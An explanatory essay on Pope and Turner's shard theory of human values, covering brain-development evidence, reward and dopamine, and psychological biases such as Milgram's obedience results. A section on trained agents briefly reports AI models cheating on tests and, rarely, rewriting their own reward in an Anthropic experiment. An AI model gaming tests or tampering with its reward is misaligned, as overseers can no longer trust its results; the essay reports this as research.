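# "The Shard Theory of Human Values" by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (2022)

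## The 2022 essay and what it assumes about the brain

Shard theory is an account of where human values come from. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in September 2022. Their essay appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. They hold that people learn their values. Genes supply fairly simple circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue and strengthen whatever thinking led up to them. After years of this, a person has many separate influences on their choices, which Pope and Turner call shards. Each shard is strongest in situations like those in which it formed.

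Pope and Turner came to human psychology from AI. People are the only learners we have observed coming to care about each other, so anyone hoping to build a machine that cares about people has only one working example to study.

A month earlier, David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) gave an overview of the same ideas. Udell wrote it at SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and thanked Pope and Turner for feedback. He presents the theory more broadly, as a research program about any system that learns from reward, and says more about how values bargain with one another. He also writes that the attempt "is probably not going to pan out".

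Pope and Turner use "value" to mean any context-dependent influence on decisions, including both caring for a friend and the pull of a donut. This is broader than ordinary usage, and it makes the theory easier to defend because it includes preferences that nobody thinks are genetic, such as liking one particular river. It is harder to tell whether people also learn the deeper concerns usually called values.

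The essay takes some of its vocabulary from machine learning. Reward is the signal that inborn circuits send when something like sugar arrives. Credit assignment determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. In an example from CHAI's short notice of the essay, also titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to telling a joke. Self-supervised learning means predicting what one will sense or think next and correcting the errors. A world model is the learned internal picture of how things are and what actions would lead to.

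The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out with roughly random local wiring.
2. The brain learns by prediction, and this builds the world model.
3. The brain learns by reinforcement: reward makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely in similar contexts.

Support for the third assumption comes largely from research on dopamine. The second is rarely disputed. Pope and Turner take it from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its next inputs. Udell adds an engineering argument that reward is too rare to make a randomly wired network competent in a complicated world, whereas every glance offers something to predict, such as what lies at the edge of vision. This suggests that a brain that starts out random would need prediction, but it leaves open whether brains do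 start out random, which is what most of the dispute has been about.

### Learning from scratch

The first assumption comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*). In his *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He thinks the cortex, the cerebellum, and the striatum (a set of deeper structures) all learn from scratch, and that they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The brainstem and hypothalamus do not learn from scratch and work from birth. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects incoming birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Byrnes originally included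 the whole telencephalon, the large forebrain division that contains the cortex, but in July 2024 he called that too broad and excluded one component, the pallidum.

In Byrnes's account, the genes specify the rules by which neurons change, the large-scale wiring diagram, and how fast and when each region learns, so the brain does not start as a blank slate. A region could have all of that and still contribute nothing useful on the first day. The essay expresses this qualification with the word "locally", which is easy to drop. Udell leaves it out, writing of a newborn with a randomly initialized neocortex.

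Byrnes's evidence includes newborns' useful behavior, which seems to come from below the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who say that the cortex does not yet control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. The cortex also looks broadly similar throughout, although different regions handle vision, language and planning. A single learning procedure given different inputs would explain this, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

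The cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells appear to mix incoming signals in locally random combinations. A genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the comparable part of their brains is wired. Any circuit that receives these mixed signals therefore has to learn what they mean.

Byrnes says, though, that most of his confidence comes from having spent years trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, without hitting a dead end. An outsider should give this less weight than he does, because its value as evidence depends on how strict his explanations are. He also names as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who would expect the cortex to contain inborn, specialized machinery.

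Neuroscience published since 2025 has made it harder to picture the early cortex as random. Van der Molen and colleagues (2025) studied brain organoids, small cultures of brain tissue that have never received input from a sense organ. The neurons still fired in structured sequences, and the researchers concluded that an architecture laid down during development constrains those sequences. When UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced the result, it went further and suggested that the brain comes with instructions for navigating the world, but the finding does not establish that. Ordered firing is evidence of ordered circuits, and the study did not show that the sequences represent anything in the world.

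*Functional organization of the human visual system at birth* (2025) uses resting brain scans of 584 newborns to show that the visual cortex is already divided into three pathways within hours of birth. A 2026 review, *Functional brain connectivity from the fetal period through infancy*, finds large-scale organization before birth, with sensory and motor systems settling early and the higher association networks much later. Both findings are compatible with Byrnes's view, since he already attributes the brain's large-scale wiring to genes.

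A result from slightly older infants is more of a problem for his view. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, showed pictures from twelve categories to awake two-month-olds in a scanner and obtained usable data from 101 of them. Activity in the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognize objects, already grouped the pictures by category, even after the researchers controlled for size, color, elongation and compactness. It also distinguished animate from inanimate things, though weakly. The correlation between this distinction and the brain patterns was 0.20 at two months, compared with 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

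Two months is early, but infants have already had some experience by then. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that the infants' patterns resembled those in an artificial neural network, which suggests that a learner could pick up the relevant features from visual input alone. Nature Asia's report on the study (2026) leaves open how much comes from experience and how much is inherited.

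Older animal studies suggest that the categories themselves are learned. Scientific American's *Born Ready* reports that the neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone found no face-selective responses in monkeys raised without seeing faces. She thinks animals are born with visual maps and that experience builds categories on top of them. The evidence as of 2026 best fits her picture, in which the cortex has pathways, maps and rhythms from the start and acquires categories quickly with use. "Roughly random" describes such a cortex poorly. Turner can accept this, because he regards learning from scratch as sufficient but not necessary for his next argument.

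### Why genes cannot simply attach a feeling to a concept

Turner published this argument, which he calls information inaccessibility, in July 2022. It starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a network to care about trees. The trained network will probably have some internal concept of a tree, but nobody can tell before training which connections will hold that concept, so nobody can write code in advance that reads it off. Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to genes and the brain.

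The fear of death is an example. When a child acquires the concept of death, some set of neurons comes to represent it, and those neurons differ from person to person. Byrnes, defending the argument, allowed that most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimeter, but he doubted that the match extends to individual neurons.

An inborn circuit that produced fear whenever a person thought of death would have to connect to the specific neurons that represent death. Genes would have to specify that connection before the concept exists, when it isn't predictable which neurons will represent it. Turner concludes that genes cannot do this, and that people who fear death must have come to fear it less directly.

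By contrast, the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, are in a predictable place. Genes could therefore build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to those cells, and have it trigger reward. Turner accepts circuits like that, but he denies that genes can build detectors for thoughts about one's own family, seeking power or cheating on a partner. He extends the point to several well-known biases.

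In an appendix he puts the matter as a three-way choice, at least one part of which must be true:

- The problem of reaching learned concepts is solvable for AI, and evolution solved it in people.
- Evolution solved it in some way that AI developers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly reach most of the interesting things that go on in a human mind.

The first or the third, he thinks, would be enormous news for AI alignment. He believes the third.

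Turner also considers the objection that concepts might form in reliable positions relative to each other, with edge detectors in one place, shape detectors in the next, and the concept of a person a predictable distance further on. He replies that the brains of people born blind divide up the work differently, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else, and an inborn circuit wired to the usual location would miss it. Blind people would then lack whatever concern for others that circuit was supposed to supply. Turner infers that the circuit either does not exist or does not explain why people care about each other.

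This is the weakest step in the argument. Sight does affect how the brain organizes itself, as Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*. But Stanford's description of research on infants' brains notes that the areas for faces, words and places lie in similar positions across adults, and that researchers still debate why. Ratan Murty and colleagues reported in 2020 that when people blind from birth feel model faces with their hands, they show a face-selective response in the same region as sighted people. Blindness may therefore change where the brain represents some concepts much less than Turner supposes. The main argument still holds, because a shared region doesn't give the location of a particular thought, but a rough connection to the right region might be enough if learning supplied the detail.

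Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. In late August 2022 he lowered that estimate to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute over why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to work tracing it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute is a fair warning against using "innate" as an explanation, but it has little bearing on whether genes can reach a concept.

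Readers of Turner's post proposed two ways around the obstacle. One begins with the fact that animals were regulating hunger, danger and mating long before any of them had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from those older control systems, as sensations from inside the body, and learned to predict them. For example, the sight of a threatening stranger with a weapon sets off an old bodily alarm, and the cortex learns to expect the alarm. On this account, the learned concept of an armed stranger becomes linked to the inborn circuit as it forms, so genes do not have to locate the concept. Turner conceded that his post should have discussed this older machinery. But he asked what evidence there is that the mechanism gives genes any influence over abstract concepts, and he did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify.

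The other proposal is that a crude inborn detector trains a more refined learned one. Newly hatched chicks, for example, follow large moving things nearby, which are nearly always their parents. During a short early window, this rough detector trains the brain to recognize the parents themselves, and the learned recognition then takes over. As this mechanism would predict, chicks can also imprint on a human or a glider. The commenter who proposed this thought that attraction, jealousy and empathy could develop in similar ways, each from its own set of rough cues.

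Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can directly see, so it isn't an example of the problem. He asked what the rough cue could be for a concept like "this person is cheating me", and found the candidates he could think of implausible. Pope agreed that genes can steer learning through the senses.

By this point the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept inborn signals and a great deal of learning. Turner is probably right that no gene builds a detector for the thought of death. But genes could still strongly influence which concepts come to matter to people, because the right set of bodily signals and rough detectors could make some concerns almost inevitable in any normal childhood. How much the theory can explain with "simple" reward circuits depends on the number of such signals, which nobody in the exchange knew.

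### The objection from heritability

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized the first assumption on different grounds. He called shard theory a relatively blank-slate view and contrasted it with behavior genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences between people. The field's central measure is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a given population that is statistically due to genetic variation.

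Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found a mean heritability of 0.49, usually with a negligible contribution from the twins' shared home environment. Many of those traits are physical or medical, so the average doesn't measure the heritability of values. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed findings that religious belief, moral intuitions, food preferences and many other traits are partly heritable. He added that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from around 20% in infancy to around 80% in adulthood. He argued that heritability should instead fall with age if genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest.

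Newer genetic work supports the general point but makes the numbers less certain. Estimates made directly from DNA tend to be lower than those from twin studies, especially for behavior. In 2022, Howe and colleagues compared siblings, which removes much of the variation between families, and found that the apparent effects of genetic variants shrank for several traits, including educational attainment and cognitive ability. That genes have some influence on values is about as well established as anything in this area, but the 40% figure for politics is a rough estimate for particular populations.

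Miller also thought the inaccessibility argument proved too much. If genes cannot "scan" an adult brain for the concept of death, he wrote, then by the same logic they could not build a spine or a retina. This objection conflates evolution with development. Natural selection can favor any outcome that affects survival, and Turner agrees that it has shaped people to avoid dying. He is asking what the genes build in each new brain to produce that behavior. Genes can build a spine without any information about what its owner will later learn, but to build a circuit aimed at one learned concept, they would need that information.

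When a reader of the essay raised the same twin evidence, Turner replied that mathematical ability is also heritable, though hardly anyone thinks that genes contain mathematics. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons are first wired in areas that later handle numbers. He expects something similar for biases. Byrnes pointed out an even simpler explanation for values, which is that people may inherit different reward circuits. Someone with a stronger inborn response to company will tend to value company more, without needing a gene that refers to friendship.

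Byrnes also offered an explanation for the rise with age. People take time to find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. A child who is temperamentally inclined toward authoritarian politics but has never heard an authoritarian argument will not hold authoritarian views, but may well hold them by thirty. The reward circuits also change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty.

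So heritability cannot settle the dispute over mechanism. As Miller stresses, it measures differences between people. It does not measure how a trait develops in any one of them. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers and most exceptions are due to accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low, even though genes build the hand. Political outlook can be substantially heritable without any inborn circuit for politics. The figures do rule out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same reward circuits and the same capacity to learn, and upbringing accounts for the differences.

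Pope and Turner never committed to that version, but their theory suggests that the situations in which a child meets reward matter a great deal. Children in one household share many of those situations, yet in the twin studies this makes them only slightly more alike as adults. Shard theorists can reply that siblings have different friends and luck, and seek out different things. They would then need to say which experiences shape a child's values, and the essay gives no way to identify them in advance.

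## How reward is said to build a value

Pope and Turner's most detailed account of how a value forms is a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. They call the story speculative, and in it they suppose the baby was born with a circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar.

At first the baby has no useful picture of the room. Her hand happens to close on a juice pouch, she gets a sip, and reward strengthens whatever in her brain led to the sip. So far she has only a reflex, roughly "if there is a juice pouch in the middle of my view, move my arm toward it". When the pouch is behind her, she acts just as she would if there were no juice.

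Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what she will see and feel, and so develops a crude world model that includes things out of sight. Suppose this model represents a juice pouch behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex, and drinks. The reward strengthens both turning and grabbing in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. Her belief can now trigger juice-seeking, which previously required seeing a pouch.

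Learning to predict has also taught her what her own movements do. A rule such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it" requires little beyond these predictions, and acting on it often leads to reward. Pope and Turner see the beginnings of planning in rules like this. The juice-shard is the whole cluster, including the first reflex.

Other rewards build other shards, perhaps one for the company of friendly adults. A baby who kept turning between the juice and the adult would get neither, so Pope and Turner expect learning to weed out such dithering. They call the process that settles on one plan "bidding". An active juice-shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and perhaps against plans that it predicts won't. This only means that the shard fires in a way that made juice-getting plans more likely to be chosen in the past.

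They do not say how the bids combine. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who wrote a summary and critique of shard theory in December 2022, gives a toy version in a footnote. Each shard i puts out a number bᵢ, and the agent follows that shard's advice with probability

P(i) = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

In an example with invented numbers, the adult-shard bids 1. The juice-shard bids 2 when juice is in sight and wins 73% of the time, but it bids 0.5 when juice is out of sight and wins 38% of the time. The baby tends to choose differently in the two cases even though her shards are the same.

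The formula doesn't specify what keeps the baby on a plan once she has started it. If she drew a new winner every second, she would abandon the visible juice on about one draw in four. The formula also leaves open how to combine bids from shards that agree, and the juice story doesn't settle this. Suppose two shards each bid 1 for the same plan and a rival bids 2 for another. If the agent first adds up the bids for each plan, each plan wins half the time. In Chan's version, where the agent follows one shard at a time, the pair's plan wins only 42% of the time.

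### Which thoughts get the credit

Reward can build a juice-shard only if credit assignment strengthens roughly the right things. Udell thinks the inborn part of this process is crude. In *Shard Theory*, he suggests that it might compare what the brain was doing over the last 30 seconds with what it was doing just before that, and strengthen everything new. Old, simple circuits could do this because it doesn't require understanding why the reward came.

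The reinforcement rule also cannot distinguish actions that led to a reward from actions that happened around the same time. In Udell's example, a baby cries until a lollipop comes near, then grabs at the bright red disk. The rule strengthens the crying and the grabbing together, which is how separate reflexes come to form chains. It would equally strengthen a stray kick from the same half minute. But kicking doesn't bring lollipops, and the next kick may well come before something unpleasant, so the baby would be left with a tic at most.

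Behavior that tends to lead to sugar keeps getting stronger. Many behaviors do, because lollipops turn up in many settings and many cues predict them a little better than chance. Udell concludes that the child ends up with many overlapping values, whereas a rival view predicts that she would come to value a single stand-in for reward. He also thinks this makes it fairly easy to get a child to care about a particular thing, since it only has to contribute to reward in the situations where she learns.

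Half a minute is too short to cover much of what people learn from, such as studying in March for an exam in June. Udell worries more that people seem to get better at credit assignment as they age. An adult can realize years later, with no new reward or punishment, which of her decisions was the mistake, and act differently afterward. If a fixed inborn rule does the strengthening, becoming wiser should not change how it works. Udell guesses that shards learn to influence what the brain practices predicting, for instance by steering it away from certain thoughts, but he calls this underexplained.

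A reader of Turner's overview thought that older people simply have better world models, and doubted that a 40-year-old would be better than an 18-year-old at working out what caused what in an unfamiliar computer game. Turner suspected that people build a sophisticated form of credit assignment on top of a crude inborn one, though he did not know how.

### Why the shard aims at juice

Although the sugar circuit drives the learning, Pope and Turner argue that the shard that forms pushes for futures in which the baby drinks juice, not for whatever activates the circuit. Reward strengthened the thinking behind her decision, which involved where the pouch was and how to reach it. The thought "If this will activate my sugar circuit, do it" played no part in the decision, so reward did not strengthen it.

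"The Shard Theory of Human Values" explains in the same way why most people refuse wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward circuitry directly, for instance with an electrode. An adult who loves juice may know what the electrode would do. But she also predicts that she would drink less juice with it in place, so her juice-shard steers her away from it, as do her other shards.

Pope and Turner allow that pleasure-seeking shards can form too. If someone eats cake while thinking about how good it will taste, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led to eating it. Turner concedes more in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If he is right, the argument that people come to value things other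 than pleasure is stronger for friends than for food.

People's refusal to wirehead gives shard theory less support than it seems to, because anyone who wants something other than reward would refuse, whether or not their values come in shards. Some of the reluctance may just be attachment to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would disconnect if they learned that they had been living in a machine that supplied all their experiences. When he told them nothing about their life outside the machine, around half chose to stay.

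Animals that have had their brains electrically stimulated want more of it. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever over and over to switch on the current. Pope and Turner's mechanism predicts this, because pressing the lever comes just before the reward. The mechanism can also explain why people don't start stimulating their own brains this way.

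### What the dopamine evidence supports

The juice story needs a signal in the brain that strengthens what came before it. The leading candidate is dopamine, and the standard account of what dopamine neurons signal is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the brain predicted from its previous situation, and V(s′) is the future reward it predicts from its present one. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When δ is positive, things have turned out better than the brain predicted.

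This gets around the half-minute limit. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and we ignore γ, the first drop is unexpected, so δ is 1. Once a monkey has learned that a light always comes before the juice, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. When the juice then arrives as predicted, δ is 0, and if no juice comes, δ is −1. The light now produces the signal that the juice used to produce, so it can strengthen whatever leads to the light. Learning can move back step by step in this way over long delays.

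Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in this pattern, including the dip when an expected reward fails to arrive. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that the signal can cause learning. Rats that already know one cue for sugar water normally learn little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the reward no longer surprises them. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

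Newer experiments have complicated the standard account. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine signals in mice fit better with a process that looks back from a reward to find its cause. This is, if anything, closer to credit assignment as Pope and Turner describe it. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that prediction errors can explain such results if the model of the task is realistic enough. Luke Coddington and colleagues found in 2023 that dopamine in untrained mice seemed to set how fast they learned a behavior, and that learning the behavior did not depend on first learning to predict value. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal in the back of the striatum that tracks how unexpected a movement is, regardless of reward, and strengthens choices the animal often repeats.

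All of this is compatible with reward strengthening what led to it, but Greenstreet's result suggests that some habits grow through repetition alone, which Pope and Turner's account leaves out. Older work on habits also complicates their juice story, in which reflexes grow into plans, because it shows a plan becoming a reflex in rats. Rats that have learned to press a lever for a food press less after experimenters make that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, even in a test where no food comes, so they seem to be acting on what they expect to get. Rats trained for much longer tend to keep pressing anyway.

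It is less clear whether a brain that learns to predict reward also chooses by predicted reward. If people just pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, separate shards explain little about their choices. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, thinks people pursue reward, but badly. They imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each one seems. Someone offered a machine that supplies perfect experiences pictures the family they would leave behind, and that picture outweighs everything else. Herd expects better reasoners to pursue reward more accurately.

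His view is closer to the juice story than it seems, because V is a learned guess that the brain computes from whatever it is imagining. If a baby's rewards have come from juice, V will be high for imagined juice but need not be high for an imagined electrode, which has never preceded any reward she received. So a planner that picked the highest V could also go for the juice and decline the electrode.

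The overlap makes it harder to say what shards add. One reader of the essay compared its account to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that uses a "value network" to estimate how good a position is. Neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so a single value network might behave just like a collection of shards, and the dopamine experiments do not distinguish between the two.

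### Penalties with no simple trigger

Sugar is an easy case because the tongue detects it. Pope and Turner also raise a much harder one, in which someone sends an embarrassing text message while drunk and later feels bad about it. The bad feeling acts as a penalty, making them less likely to do it again. If genes cannot locate learned concepts, no inborn circuit recognizes an embarrassing text, and Pope and Turner admit that they don't understand what triggers the penalty.

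Byrnes builds on the idea that the cortex learns to predict older bodily signals. He proposes that learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, connect the brain's world model to its inborn circuits. For example, when food reaches the mouth, an inborn circuit corrects the predictor for saliva, because there should have been saliva already. Eventually the person salivates while reading a menu.

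Embarrassment could work the same way. If children have an inborn bad reaction to some simple sign of other people's displeasure, a predictor trained on those occasions might fire years later when they remember a text message. This would also help with Udell's puzzle, because a thought alone could bring a penalty.

Byrnes similarly thinks that people are born with the disgust reaction, a set of muscle movements and feelings, but learn the concept of disgust, which differs between cultures. He thinks they also learn most of the situations that trigger the reaction, such as hearing someone say they are about to lick their own armpit.

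Turner's question about rough cues applies here too, because each predictor needs something inborn to correct it. Nobody in the discussion of Udell's overview could say what that would be for deception, and Byrnes does not know which inborn reactions underlie people's concern with status. His predictors would also change shard theory somewhat. If learned thoughts can trigger penalties, reward no longer depends only on simple signals like sugar, and it becomes harder to say where the reward circuitry ends and a person's values begin. According to Chan, shard theorists disagree about whether reward can depend on the world model.

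### Whether trained agents seek reward

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by Turner, makes the same argument about machines. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the robot's computations about trash. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, nothing in its training gives it a motive to press the button. A smart enough robot would also predict that pressing the button would result in less trash being put away in future.

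Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the highest possible reward, but Turner argues that these theorems depend on conditions no real learner meets. If the theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it.

Training also selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and some people conclude that it will produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training favors going to red things as much as seeking reward.

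Chan thinks this gets less convincing as training gets broader. With enough variety in the tasks, the goal will sometimes be blue, and an agent that goes to red things will get less reward. Fewer features will always accompany reward, until an agent that pursues reward itself has the advantage. Byrnes objected that programmers will try to design training to prevent this, and that no learner in the real world ever finishes learning. Byrnes himself has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would get addicted. Chan replied that programmers have to judge their designs by some second measure, and will then be selecting for that measure too.

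Chan's argument is weaker for people. A childhood covers a wide range of situations, but it is far too short to eliminate every value that sometimes fails to bring reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly after reward without building a model of where actions lead. People often plan with such a model, so the argument does not automatically apply to them. The writer Gwern Branwen thinks it fails even for those methods. He describes a network that learns to choose between two options, one of which is rewarded. A simple network learns to pick the left option and keeps picking it after the reward moves to the right. A network that also receives the history of its rewards can learn to try left a few times, perhaps five, and then switch to the right without further training. A learning rule that does not pursue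 reward can therefore produce a system that does. But getting the reward is the task in this game, so the example does not show whether the network would pursue the reward or the task if the two required different actions.

Turner has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when an agent does not yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before any reinforcement begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it on its own.

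Turner cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on increasingly blatant ways to cheat, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward. The model rewrote its reward in well under 1% of trials. Models do often cheat on tasks, for example by writing in the answers a test expects, but Turner thinks this shows only that they find unintended solutions.

The revision applies even to babies, who know nothing about reward circuits, because a baby does know what it is like for something to taste good. If she can anticipate that feeling, reward can strengthen the thought of it from very early on, along with the thought of the juice. The order in which children learn things therefore gives less reason than Turner supposed to expect pleasure to be a secondary motive.

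### Precursors

Others had proposed much of this before. Neuroscientists have long thought that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, choose among competing actions. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* uses the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as an example. Separate regions of its forebrain handle behaviors such as tracking prey or clinging to a rock. Each region sends the striatum a "bid" that reflects how valuable its behavior would be at that moment, and the basal ganglia hold back every behavior except the one with the strongest bid.

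A reader who noticed the match thought it made shard theory more likely to be right. The match supports the idea of bidding, though with a definite winner instead of Chan's lottery. It doesn't show that the bidders are learned, because a lamprey may well be born with its circuits for clinging and fleeing.

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series on the mind as a collection of subagents, had also described subagents that send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, partly based on past reinforcement. Chan had argued that shards differ from subagents because shards need not plan or act rationally. Sotala pointed out that some of his subagents were just habits, and Chan agreed that Sotala's work was closer to shard theory than to the models Chan had in mind. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, had already combined predictive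 processing with a mind made of many agents.

Kulveit apparently also wrote a critical review of Pope and Turner's essay on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users review older posts each year. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* records a $50 prize for his review of Turner's companion piece on genes and concepts. The essay's reviewer thought that most of its claims were at least approximately true but that almost none of the true ones were original, and traced them mainly to predictive processing and multi-agent models. The new claims seemed confused to the reviewer, including the one about genes and what the reviewer called "naive RL intuitions".

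Voters on the site may have shared the doubts about genes but not those about reward. In *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Reward is not the optimization target* came fifth, the essay 49th, and the piece on genes 146th out of 161 posts with a positive score.

The reviewer's complaint that the new vocabulary makes existing research harder to find and use is more serious than the complaint that the theory is unoriginal, because an unoriginal theory can still be true. For example, a "juice-shard" could be a habit, a plan to get juice or a learned estimate of value, and neuroscientists already have experiments for telling habits from plans.

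## Explaining biases and context-dependent choices

Pope and Turner get most of their explanations from the rule that a shard is strongest in situations like those in which it formed, whatever shards turn out to be in the brain. People's choices should therefore vary with the setting even when nothing important has changed. Turner notices, for example, that he is keener to make plans with friends when he is already with them. He and Pope think many of the patterns psychologists call biases are by-products of ordinary learning.

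### Helping people nearby

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a pond in which a child is drowning. Most people would wade in and ruin their clothes, but few give what the clothes cost to save a child in another country. To explain this difference, Pope and Turner suggest that people may have an inborn circuit that rewards the sight of a smile. Over the years, this reward would strengthen the thoughts that led someone to make children happy or keep them safe, almost always in person. The resulting shard would activate strongly when a child is in view, less when someone only knows that the child exists, and barely at all at the thought that people are suffering somewhere.

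The essay contrasts this with an evolutionary explanation, in which we are born indifferent to outsiders because our ancestors lived in small groups. If Turner is right about genes and learned concepts, genes could not build a circuit for "distant stranger", but the bias wouldn't require one. If the sight and sound of distress upset people from birth, they will be moved more by seeing a child drown in a pond than by reading about it in a report, whatever their history of reward.

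Research on toddlers gives this rival some support. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-olds hand back things an adult has dropped, even without a reward. In 2008 they found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. Simple reinforcement predicts that the rewarded children would help more. Shard theorists could reply that the children were thinking about the toy, so the reward strengthened an interest in toys, but they would need a way to check this.

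Pope and Turner explain scope insensitivity in the same way. People will pay more to protect more children, but the amount rises far more slowly than the number of children, perhaps logarithmically. If so, going from 100 children to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. On their account, concern for others formed mostly in one-on-one encounters, and nothing in those encounters would make it a thousand times stronger for a thousand children.

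Donation experiments partly support this. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Shard theory can explain why adding statistics lowered donations, because they make the situation less like meeting a child, but it could have explained an increase just as easily.

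Scope insensitivity also appears where people have little experience of helping. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked households what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Hardly anyone has learned to care about oily birds one at a time, so a more general explanation seems better here: people picture one bird and pay for how the picture makes them feel.

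### Obedience in Milgram's experiments

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven and told them the study was about memory. Each man acted as a teacher, and an accomplice in the next room acted as the learner. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he went silent. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

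In Milgram's obedience experiment, none of the 40 participants stopped before 300 volts, and 26 continued to 450, many of them sweating and trembling. Yale psychology students who had read a description of the setup predicted that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts.

The rule gives a reasonable account of both results. Most adults have years of reward behind them for doing what teachers and bosses tell them, and the laboratory resembles those situations. Reading about it at a desk does not, so the students would feel the concern for the victim without the pull to obey. The rule also implies that moving the experimenter away should reduce obedience, and so should bringing the learner closer. Milgram's later variations, each with 40 participants, went that way:

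| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 |
| Learner's voice audible through the wall | 25 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 |

Scientific American describes a pilot version in which the learner gave no sign of distress and almost everyone continued to the end. Researchers at SWPS University revisited the experiments and again found both distance effects, as Medical Xpress reported in *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). In pooled data from 21 of Milgram's conditions, 43.6% of the 740 participants went to the maximum. Both distances mattered, as did how legitimate the experimenter seemed and whether others in the room resisted.

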